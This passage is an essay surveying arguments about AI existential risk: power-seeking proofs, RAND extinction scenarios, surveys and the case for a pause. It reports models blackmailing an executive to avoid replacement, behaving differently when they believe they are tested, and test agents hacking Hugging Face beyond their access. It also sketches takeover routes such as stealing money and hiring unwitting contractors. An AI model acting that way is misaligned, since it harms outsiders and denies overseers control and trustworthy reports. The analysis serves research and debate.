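The proofs cover optimal agents that can see the whole state of their world, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many non-optimal agents, provided that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only insofar as they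 optimise the reward function they were trained on. This is a strong assumption, because training could leave a system with habits that used to earn reward without making it pursue reward.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They didn't prove this, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

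### From seeking power to seizing it

Thorstad thinks this gap is very large. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone who argues that machines threaten humanity's survival has to show that the machines would want power badly enough to disempower everyone permanently.

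Power in Turner's sense is much less than that. An agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from being better able to achieve its goals.

Thorstad then objects to the method of counting states. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, Dreamland contains the best state in ten out of every twelve orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should now choose Dreamland. Either they would, and the danger has an easy fix, or a clever machine would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, and counting states is a poor guide to what machines would do.

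The second answer seems right. The number of states depends on how someone defines them, so the theorems can't give the probability that a real machine would resist its operators. But this doesn't refute Omohundro's argument. The chess robot still has a reason to stay on, because it expects to win games if it does and can't win any while switched off.

Thorstad also objects that reshuffling a machine's values reveals little about how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out otherwise. His upbringing pushed him firmly in one direction, and training could do the same for a machine. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Experiments are then needed to find out how well training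 works.

### Machines without minds

Some critics think the discussion credits machines with minds they don't have. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls true AI "utterly implausible". His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught, within 16 hours of its release, to deny the Holocaust. He says it worked no better than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever people spilled on it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, says that people confuse real but limited advances with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence".

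Mark Bishop, the former colleague of Warwick's who argued that computers understand nothing, argues against machine consciousness in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. If running a program could make a robot conscious, he says, there would have to be countless conscious minds everywhere, including in his cup of tea. He also follows the physicist Roger Penrose in holding that mathematicians have insights that no computation can produce.

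These arguments could all be correct without making anyone safer, as Bishop's own worry about autonomous weapons suggests. A program can send an email or fire a missile without having an inner life. Floridi's example of Tay is awkward for him too, because Tay understood nothing and still, within a day, was doing something its makers had never intended.

The objection would work if a machine needed understanding to be competent enough to be dangerous. Penrose's argument is at least relevant, since it names something machines supposedly can't do. But he would need to show that outmanoeuvring people requires mathematical insight, and most successful generals and swindlers seem to have had little of it.

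Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that evolution gave animals their survival instinct, and that machines won't have one unless somebody builds it in. Bostrom agrees that a machine need not care about survival for its own sake, and he dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. Omohundro makes the same argument about his chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

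LeCun could answer that engineers will build machines that accept being switched off, and Omohundro's theory allows for this. But a language model learns from human writing, much of it about people fighting to stay alive, so it might pick up something like a survival instinct that nobody meant to give it.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise, that machines will escape human control, concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to look at a problem more widely. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could also reflect on its goals, and might decide that a goal such as making paperclips doesn't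 matter. If the two premises use different senses of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow.

This objection is better than the ones about consciousness, but it seems to fail. To escape human control, a machine might have to think about electricity, law, money and human psychology, but all of that is reasoning about how to achieve its goal. It could also think about the goal itself and understand perfectly why people find it silly, just as a good con man knows exactly what his victims care about and uses it to rob them. The machine would still need some other concern to give it a reason to change its goal, and Bostrom has explained why it would generally try to keep the one it has.

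The objection does expose an assumption that a machine has one fixed goal and that all its reasoning serves it. Real systems may not work that way. People's aims shift as they think about them, and a machine that learned from people might be similar. That would be only partly reassuring, because its behaviour would be harder to predict.

Someone might accept that none of these objections is decisive and still think the danger too remote to worry about, or expect people to solve the problem in time, as Nicholas Agar does in his reply to Bostrom. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year with some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one per ten million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper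 limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI nearly that precisely, but Price's point means that a critic has to do more than show that the argument for danger is shaky.

### What models do under threat

Thorstad accepts that machines sometimes learn the wrong goal. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures are weak evidence about language models, which understand instructions far better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it refused and gave sensible reasons.

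But a model's behavior may not match its answers about what it would do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants in fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. It could send emails without approval. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

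Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed anyway. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument, because these models had the moral knowledge he relies on. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. They almost never did anything harmful when they faced no threat of replacement and their goal didn't conflict with the company's. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if Omohundro's argument is right.

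The experiment was very artificial, though. The researchers planted the affair in the emails and left the model few other ways to save itself. A model trained on fiction might have recognised the plot and continued it in the obvious way. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, against 6.5% when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it was just playing along with a test, but isn't conclusive, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote rather than at random. Anthropic had found no case of this behaviour in real use. The percentages show what models can do when they have few other options, but don't measure how often they will be in that situation.

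### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had done this during hacking safety tests, which it said it had configured wrongly. Part of the blame therefore lies with the people who let an attacking program reach real targets.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in a case OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI later paused some of its training, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August.

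METR looked into why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators have to infer such a motive from what agents write and do, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what drives it. If METR is right, the agents attacked because Hugging Face's computers looked like a way to get information about their scores, not because they were hostile to the company.

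This is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes harm outsiders as a means to an ordinary goal, but it is no evidence that they wish to harm anyone. It also falls short of what Thorstad asks for. The agents were already in a hacking exercise, so it is less surprising that they tried hacking, and METR's account of their motive doesn't involve power over people or a fear of shutdown.

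## Whether a machine could kill everyone, with or without robot bodies

A machine with a reason to act against people might still be unable to do them much harm, because a plan kills nobody until someone or something carries it out. The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers (2022) argued in *Trust and Cooperation* that the existential threat is "super-power" rather than superintelligence. He had in mind an AI system well below the human level that controls something like nuclear weapons. It wouldn't have to outwit anyone, because people would already have given it the means to destroy them. One example would be a faulty warning program that could launch missiles by itself.

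If he is right, limiting the intelligence of machines isn't enough, and people also have to keep fairly stupid machines away from the most destructive weapons. But an intelligent machine can still be dangerous if it starts without power, because intelligence is one way of getting power. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, which nobody had given them access to.

Kuipers notes that prediction has limits in systems where tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later. Weather is the usual example. A plan that depends on how eight billion people will react could go wrong in ways that even a superintelligence couldn't foresee.

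### Nuclear war, disease and climate

The most careful attempt to work out whether an AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a disaster as extinction if anyone survived.

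The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered a government that deliberately gives AI a role in launch decisions, an AI that deceives the people in charge, and an AI that takes control of the weapons without permission. Vermeer expects some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to make all the world's farmland radioactive. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

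In their research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) also consider it unlikely that nuclear war would directly cause extinction. They cite one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, and another that predicts much less smoke and milder effects. Kuipers's example is therefore weaker than it looks as a route to extinction, but a nuclear war could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt.

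RAND took engineered disease more seriously. Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Isolated communities would also shut themselves off as soon as they heard about the disease, so an AI would have to reach them some other way. The team couldn't determine whether the disease was likely to cause extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

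Other experts disagree about how likely engineered disease is to cause human extinction, even without a hostile AI. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the likelihood of extinction mainly from this cause "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Past epidemics don't settle the question. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. These death tolls were terrible but far short of 100%.

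RAND's clearest result came from its climate scenario. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would help cause it. The danger comes from the gases, which a human government with the same aim could presumably use too.

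In the RAND team's view, an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Requiring that a machine aim for extinction seems too strict. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, often by clearing land they wanted for something else. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a similar danger from a machine that is indifferent to human survival and alters the environment on a large scale for its own purposes. RAND answers that nobody could change the climate so drastically by accident, because it would take a huge industrial effort and a lot of concealment. That is a good answer while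 people can still stop the effort, but a machine that already controlled the factories and the governments would not need to conceal it.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would stick to three methods that people already know about. One reader reasonably asked for an example of another method. The lack of an example doesn't refute the objection, since a person can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But winning at chess is known to be possible, whereas killing every last person may be close to impossible for anyone. RAND's results are best read as covering those three methods, alone or in combination. RAND also warns that the methods could be more dangerous together, and that a small surviving population would be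 more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Who would run the power stations

A machine that killed its maintainers would normally stop working soon after. Data centres need electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and crews to repair the lines after a storm. Chips eventually fail, and replacing them takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, had over 80,000 employees in 2024, and it depends on many other companies for its machines and chemicals. According to the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

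Some sceptics think this dependence rules out extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps people's reasoning about AI risk, includes the argument that superintelligence will arrive before machines can sustain themselves without human infrastructure, so a machine that brought down civilisation would stop working while some people lived on. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because the AI would have to overcome many physical limits.

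This is a good argument about what an AI could do now, but it gives a patient machine only a reason to delay killing people. An AI's dependence on people also wouldn't prevent a machine that plans badly, or a human fanatic with an AI to help him, from starting something that kills billions. But the AI would then stop working, and nothing would hunt down the survivors.

How long a machine would have to wait depends mostly on robots. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is *Moravec's paradox*. It seems paradoxical only because people judge difficulty by how hard a task feels. Picking up a sock feels easier than long division, but it requires recognising a limp object in any position, predicting how it will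 fold, and adjusting the grip as it slips.

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had a long time to improve those abilities. Abstract reasoning is very recent, so people are probably not especially good at it, and machines can catch up more easily. A more modern explanation is that language models learned from an enormous stock of human writing, while nobody has a comparable record of what human hands feel when they tighten a bolt. Robots' mistakes also do more damage. A program that writes bad code can try again in a second, but a robot that drops a transformer breaks it.

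The paradox only describes engineering so far, and better simulations or more recordings of people at work might weaken it. While it holds, machines could surpass people at strategy and science long before they could replace electricians and miners. They would then be able to plan a world without people before they were able to run one.

Today's robots could not take over the physical work that keeps the world running. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of these repeat a narrow set of movements in one place, such as welding car doors. A machine without human helpers would need robots that could walk into an unfamiliar building, find a broken pump and fix it. Humanoid robots are the closest thing on sale, but the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 of them in 2025,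 many for research, display or simple jobs such as moving boxes.

Output could grow quickly from such a low base. If it doubled every year, it would pass 400,000 in 2030 and 13 million in 2035. Carmakers already build around 90 million vehicles a year, so the world can make tens of millions of large, complicated machines. But no robot is yet good enough for people to want to buy that many. If someone develops one, especially one that can help build more robots, output could rise much faster than it has so far, until mines, chip factories and power supplies limit it.

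The RAND team thought that an AI without human help would need "generally capable" robots to act in the physical world. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply suggests that these may not be far off, but gives no evidence. Nobody can reliably predict when they will arrive, but many companies are spending a great deal of money to make robots less clumsy, so we shouldn't rely on them staying that way.

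### Acting through people

An AI might not need robots at first, because it could use people. Kevin Warwick says a network without a body could at most run the banks, but a network that ran the banks could pay people to work for it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks an AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

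People working for an AI wouldn't have to know what they were working on. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped produce uranium for the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and most learned the purpose of their work only after the bombing. An AI could likewise split a project into ordinary-looking jobs, such as ordering parts or renting a warehouse, and give each to a different contractor.

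But Oak Ridge had the United States government behind it. A secret employer would have to worry about banks that trace payments, suppliers who ask questions and employees who go to the police. Money and devoted followers don't guarantee success either, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had near-apocalyptic beliefs, showed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that it tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks, but these remained local. An AI might be a better organiser than the cult's leaders, but it would face much the same difficulties with materials, equipment and secrecy.

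An AI could hire people to build weapons, but they couldn't keep its power stations running after the weapons had killed them, so it would still need robots. The obvious solution is to have people build the robots, which wouldn't require deception because companies want capable robots for their own reasons. An AI that hoped to replace people one day could spend years helping a robot manufacturer. The lack of bodies therefore protects people for now, but it protects them less with every improvement in robots, whoever makes it and for whatever reason.

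### Killing people and ruling them

Taking control of people might be easier for an AI than killing them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from two other outcomes: a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real say over their future and any realistic way to get it back. Disempowered people might still be alive and even rich, like the well-fed servants Samuel Butler imagined in 1863.

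Evidence for one of these outcomes isn't necessarily evidence for another. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone claiming an AI could cause extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt or survive in some remote place would fail. An AI that crashed the world's banks would cause enormous harm, but farmers could still grow food.

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND's analysis is that it asked whether an AI could kill everyone, when conquerors rarely need to do that to take control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people before the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI with that kind of control over the whole world could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

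The reply doesn't mention that the occupiers went on to murder nearly three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with help from Dutch officials and police. This supports the argument, because control of the country made killing on that scale far easier than it would have been for an enemy outside it. But the Germans had a large army of human soldiers, and the Dutch gave up because they believed they would be bombed again if they kept fighting. An AI would need an equally convincing threat. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting Germany. An AI's control could be permanent only if no such opponents remained anywhere.

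People might also lose control without any threat or surrender. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND who has modelled this process with the mathematician Alvin Moon, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no clear moment when it happens. Letting AI make decisions could feel convenient until AI has shaped every option people have left. Theodore Kaczynski had a similar worry. But handing over decisions isn't permanent in itself. A city that lets software run its water supply can take back control as long as someone still knows how to work the valves and has the authority to do so.

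Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that there was a "meaningful risk" that loss of control could be catastrophic, irreversible and very near. Chivers (2026) reported the remark under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Irreversible loss of control is also an existential catastrophe, but it needs much less weaponry than killing everyone, and possibly no robots, since people would still be alive to do the work. The machine would have to be more intelligent than Kuipers's crude system with a missile button, which could kill billions of people but couldn't govern them.

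### How likely people think it is

The largest recent survey on the question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

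The survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, pulled up by some very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. These numbers don't measure the probability of extinction alone, because a researcher who is certain that machines will leave everyone alive, but thinks they might well take over, could answer 30%.

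Other estimates cover events far less severe than human extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts whom MIT researchers questioned over three rounds in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a computer virus that did enough financial damage would count even if it killed no one.

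IDM also mentions an earlier tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Participants with a strong record of accurate forecasting in other areas put it below 1%. The tournament asked only about extinction and set a deadline, so it isn't surprising that even the specialists' figure is lower than the one from AI Impacts.

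Individual warnings in September 2026 were more alarming. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at over 10%. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that Hinton told the BBC 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping people out in a given year. Spread evenly over the decade, Hinton's figure is about 1% a year, which is at least 8,700 times higher.

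The public seems even more worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But "somewhat likely" could mean 60% to one person and 15% to another. The survey also found that 85% of those who had used chatbots thought they were at least somewhat helpful.

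Differences in wording explain much of the spread. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, which is 56 years later, even though the two events sound almost the same. People whose forecasts change that much with the phrasing probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

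Survey results also depend on who answers. Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI, or unusually annoyed by people who worry. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it used. Researchers at these companies know the newest systems best, but their views may not be typical of the field, because people who fear AI are more likely to join a company's safety team.

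Even people who agreed on every fact could reach very different estimates of the chance of extinction, because it requires several things to happen. Suppose someone gives each of RAND's four requirements a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones are met. The chance of meeting all four is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With 80% for each it is about 41%, and with 20% it is 0.16%. Moderate disagreements at each step therefore produce answers that differ by a factor of more than 250. A sceptic might also treat the requirements as independent and multiply four small numbers. Someone more worried would reply that a machine able to take over chemical plants would probably also be good at persuading people and building robots, so meeting one requirement makes the others much more likely.

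## The argument for keeping machines below a threshold

If a human-level machine might kill everyone or take control for good, one obvious response is not to build it yet. Michael Bess defends this response in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. His argument has six steps:

1. A machine either has "autonomous intelligent agency" or lacks it. A machine that has it forms aims of its own and acts on them in the physical world.
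2. People can control a machine that lacks it, but they won't get nearly as much use out of it.
3. A machine that has it will find ways around people's controls, and nobody can know in advance how it will treat them.
4. Such a machine could be a catastrophe, and might even end the human species.
5. Nobody should create something that could be catastrophic without being completely certain that it will do no harm.
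6. So people should put off creating autonomous, human-level machines until they have that certainty.

Bess accepts that things could go well and that people might watch these machines with the awe of proud parents. But the machines could also be as oblivious to people as people are to the microbes in their intestines, or mine human bodies for trace elements. People would find out how the machines behave only after building them, and by then it could be too late.

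Bess has little faith in safeguards. The best known are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Bess expects a truly intelligent machine to reinterpret such laws until they leave it free to act as it likes. For instance, a robot that must not let people come to harm could decide that the outdoors is too dangerous and lock everyone in.

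### Between a tool and a free agent

The first step is false as stated, because agency comes in degrees. An AI assistant that spends an hour repairing a program and then waits for someone to approve the changes falls between a rigid automaton and a free agent. The second step has exceptions. The protein-structure program AlphaFold has no plans of its own, yet biologists find it extremely useful.

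Bess could drop the either-or claim and say instead that machines generally become more useful and harder to control as they become more autonomous. This is plausible and still supports a limit, but people would then have to decide how much autonomy is too much, rather than forbid one clearly defined kind of machine.

The third step confuses what a machine could do with what it would want to do. Bess says an autonomous machine would revise its moral code as it saw fit, but it would have to judge any revision by the values it already had. A father who loves his children wouldn't take a pill that made him stop caring about them, however easily he could get one. By Nick Bostrom's reasoning about goals, a machine that really cared about people would likewise try to keep caring about them. The hard part is making a machine care about people in the first place, and checking that it does.

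### How much certainty to ask for

Bess bases his fifth step on the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. So a government can restrict a chemical before anyone has proved that it is poisoning a river. Bess's much stricter rule would forbid the chemical until someone had proved that it could never poison anything.

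Nobody could meet that standard. Parents can't be completely certain that their child won't grow up to start a nuclear war. Bess also thinks people can't know what autonomous machines are like until they have built them, so by his own account they can't have the certainty he demands before building the machines. His "until" therefore means "never", or close to it. In an interview discussed in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom said it was unlikely but possible that people would become so afraid of AI that they never built human-level machines, which he would consider a tragedy.

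The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. If superintelligence could stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, refusing to build it might be catastrophic too. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule, that people should avoid the worst outcome when they can't estimate the probabilities, when that outcome is unacceptable, and when they have little to gain by taking the risk. The first two conditions seem to fit AI quite well. People disagree about the third, because some expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease.

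Recent proposals require less than certainty about safety. The public statement of October 2025 calls for a scientific consensus on safety, which scientists can reach without being certain, as they have about vaccines. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans polled for the organisation behind the statement said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

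Another option is to cap the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a suggestion from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that no company should run more than about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in any month, as judged by outside assessors. Such a cap is at least possible to meet, but 1% a month comes to about 11% in a year and 26% in thirty months. It is hard to see why anyone would accept that from a single company unless the alternative were worse.

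### Delay as a way to buy time

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a different reason for delay. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and thought people needed time to solve the *control problem*, or how to control what a superintelligence would do. People could still choose the goals of earlier machines, but a superintelligence would resist attempts to change its goals, much as people resist brainwashing.

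This fits his more general advice, quoted in *Differential technological development*, to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect people against them. The order of invention can matter even if people eventually invent everything. For example, it is better to have a vaccine before someone works out how to make the virus.

Bess and Bostrom could support the same pause but disagree about when to end it. Bess sees autonomy itself as the problem, so he would continue the pause for as long as autonomous machines remain unpredictable. Bostrom thinks the value of a pause depends on how people use it, and that ten years without work on the control problem would leave them about where they started.

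### Agar's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, admits that nobody has solved the control problem but thinks this is no reason for delay. He accuses Bostrom of confusing two statements:

- **A:** Progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of wiping out humanity, and people could then do little to stop it.
- **B:** If a superintelligence formed that goal, people could do little to stop it.

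Statement A would be a good reason for delay, but Agar says Bostrom's thought experiments support only B. In one of them, a machine sealed off from the world persuades its guard to let it out. This may show that a hostile superintelligence would win, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

Even if a superintelligence that wanted to wipe out humanity would almost certainly succeed, it doesn't follow that one would be likely to want this. But the case for delaying superintelligence doesn't depend on that being likely. If there were a 5% chance that it would form such a goal, the chance of extinction would be nearly 5%. The machine could also kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

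Agar's main argument is that hostile goals would show up early, while machines were still too clumsy to achieve them. His example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there, and after the match someone switched it off. Agar expects machines to gain agency gradually, with people correcting them along the way.

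Suppose a medical computer that studies the causes of cancer forms the goal of giving people cancer. It knows a lot about tumours but little about people, so it starts recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Its operators notice and reprogram it. Agar compares correcting the machine to raising children, but thinks programmers have it easier because parents can't edit a teenager's brain. He also expects many machines to develop side by side and to restrain any that turn hostile, as human communities restrain their criminals.

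Agar then distinguishes problems that can be solved by continuing current work from those that can't. Nobody knows how to bring back a live *Tyrannosaurus* by travelling through time, and no existing line of research leads there. But in 2015, when the best electric car could go 435 kilometres on one charge, Agar thought people could reasonably plan for cars that would go over 600, because designers only had to keep improving batteries as they already were. He considers the control problem to be like the battery problem. He says its solution will come from progress in AI, so delaying that progress delays the solution.

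He also has a good objection to Bostrom's reasoning. If a superintelligence could defeat any control that people think of, a few more decades of thinking won't help, and people should give up on AI altogether. Bostrom could reply that people would use the time to give machines good goals, so that nobody would have to outwit the machines later. The objection still holds against anyone who thinks every possible safeguard is hopeless but asks only for a pause.

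### How Agar's predictions have held up

Agar was right about batteries. By 2021 an American company was selling a car with an official range of 837 kilometres. Battery designers can measure their progress in kilometres, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so it is much harder to tell whether the control problem is of the same kind.

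He was also right that agents would arrive gradually and make clumsy mistakes. People discovered both the blackmail in Anthropic's tests and the attack on Hugging Face, and were able to respond. No machine went suddenly from obeying people to conquering the world, and people have had several chances to try again.

His account of how people would correct machines has proved less accurate. He imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code, but the behavior of today's leading systems depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. No single line of code makes a system blackmail an executive. Engineers can retrain the system, but they can't be sure that this removes the problem rather than hiding it.

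Hidden faults are the bigger difficulty for Agar, because people can correct only the faults they notice, even if they have plenty of time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much less often when it wrote that it thought it was being tested. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), says a growing body of evidence suggests that AI systems are beginning to understand their own situation, and warns that a misaligned superintelligence could use that understanding to hide its misalignment.

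People also cannot count on machines to restrain each other. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. Copies of one model are likely to share the same faults, though Agar may still be right about machines with different makers and goals.

Agar's claim that delay also delays the solution has some support. According to Gan, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Researchers couldn't have run the blackmail experiment in 2016, for example, because no model then could have managed a company's email. But research on existing models could continue during a pause on building stronger ones. Gan distinguishes a pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers from one in which they shift the computing power used for building stronger models to safety research. Agar's claim is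 a good objection to the first kind of pause but a much weaker one to the second.

### What a year of delay costs

Agar also objects that delay would postpone the benefits of AI. He hopes that machine learning will find patterns in cancer that are too complicated for human researchers to find. He compares the risk of going ahead to that of going for a jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is still worth it for most people. This suggests estimating the risks of going ahead and of delaying, then comparing the numbers.

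Suppose superintelligence would put an end to most deaths, and count only the people who are alive today. About 60 million people die every year out of some 8.2 billion, which is 0.73%. If people could build superintelligence now, waiting a year would cost about 60 million lives, while extinction would cost all 8.2 billion. So a year's delay pays if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The exact condition is:

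p − p′ > d × (1 − p′)

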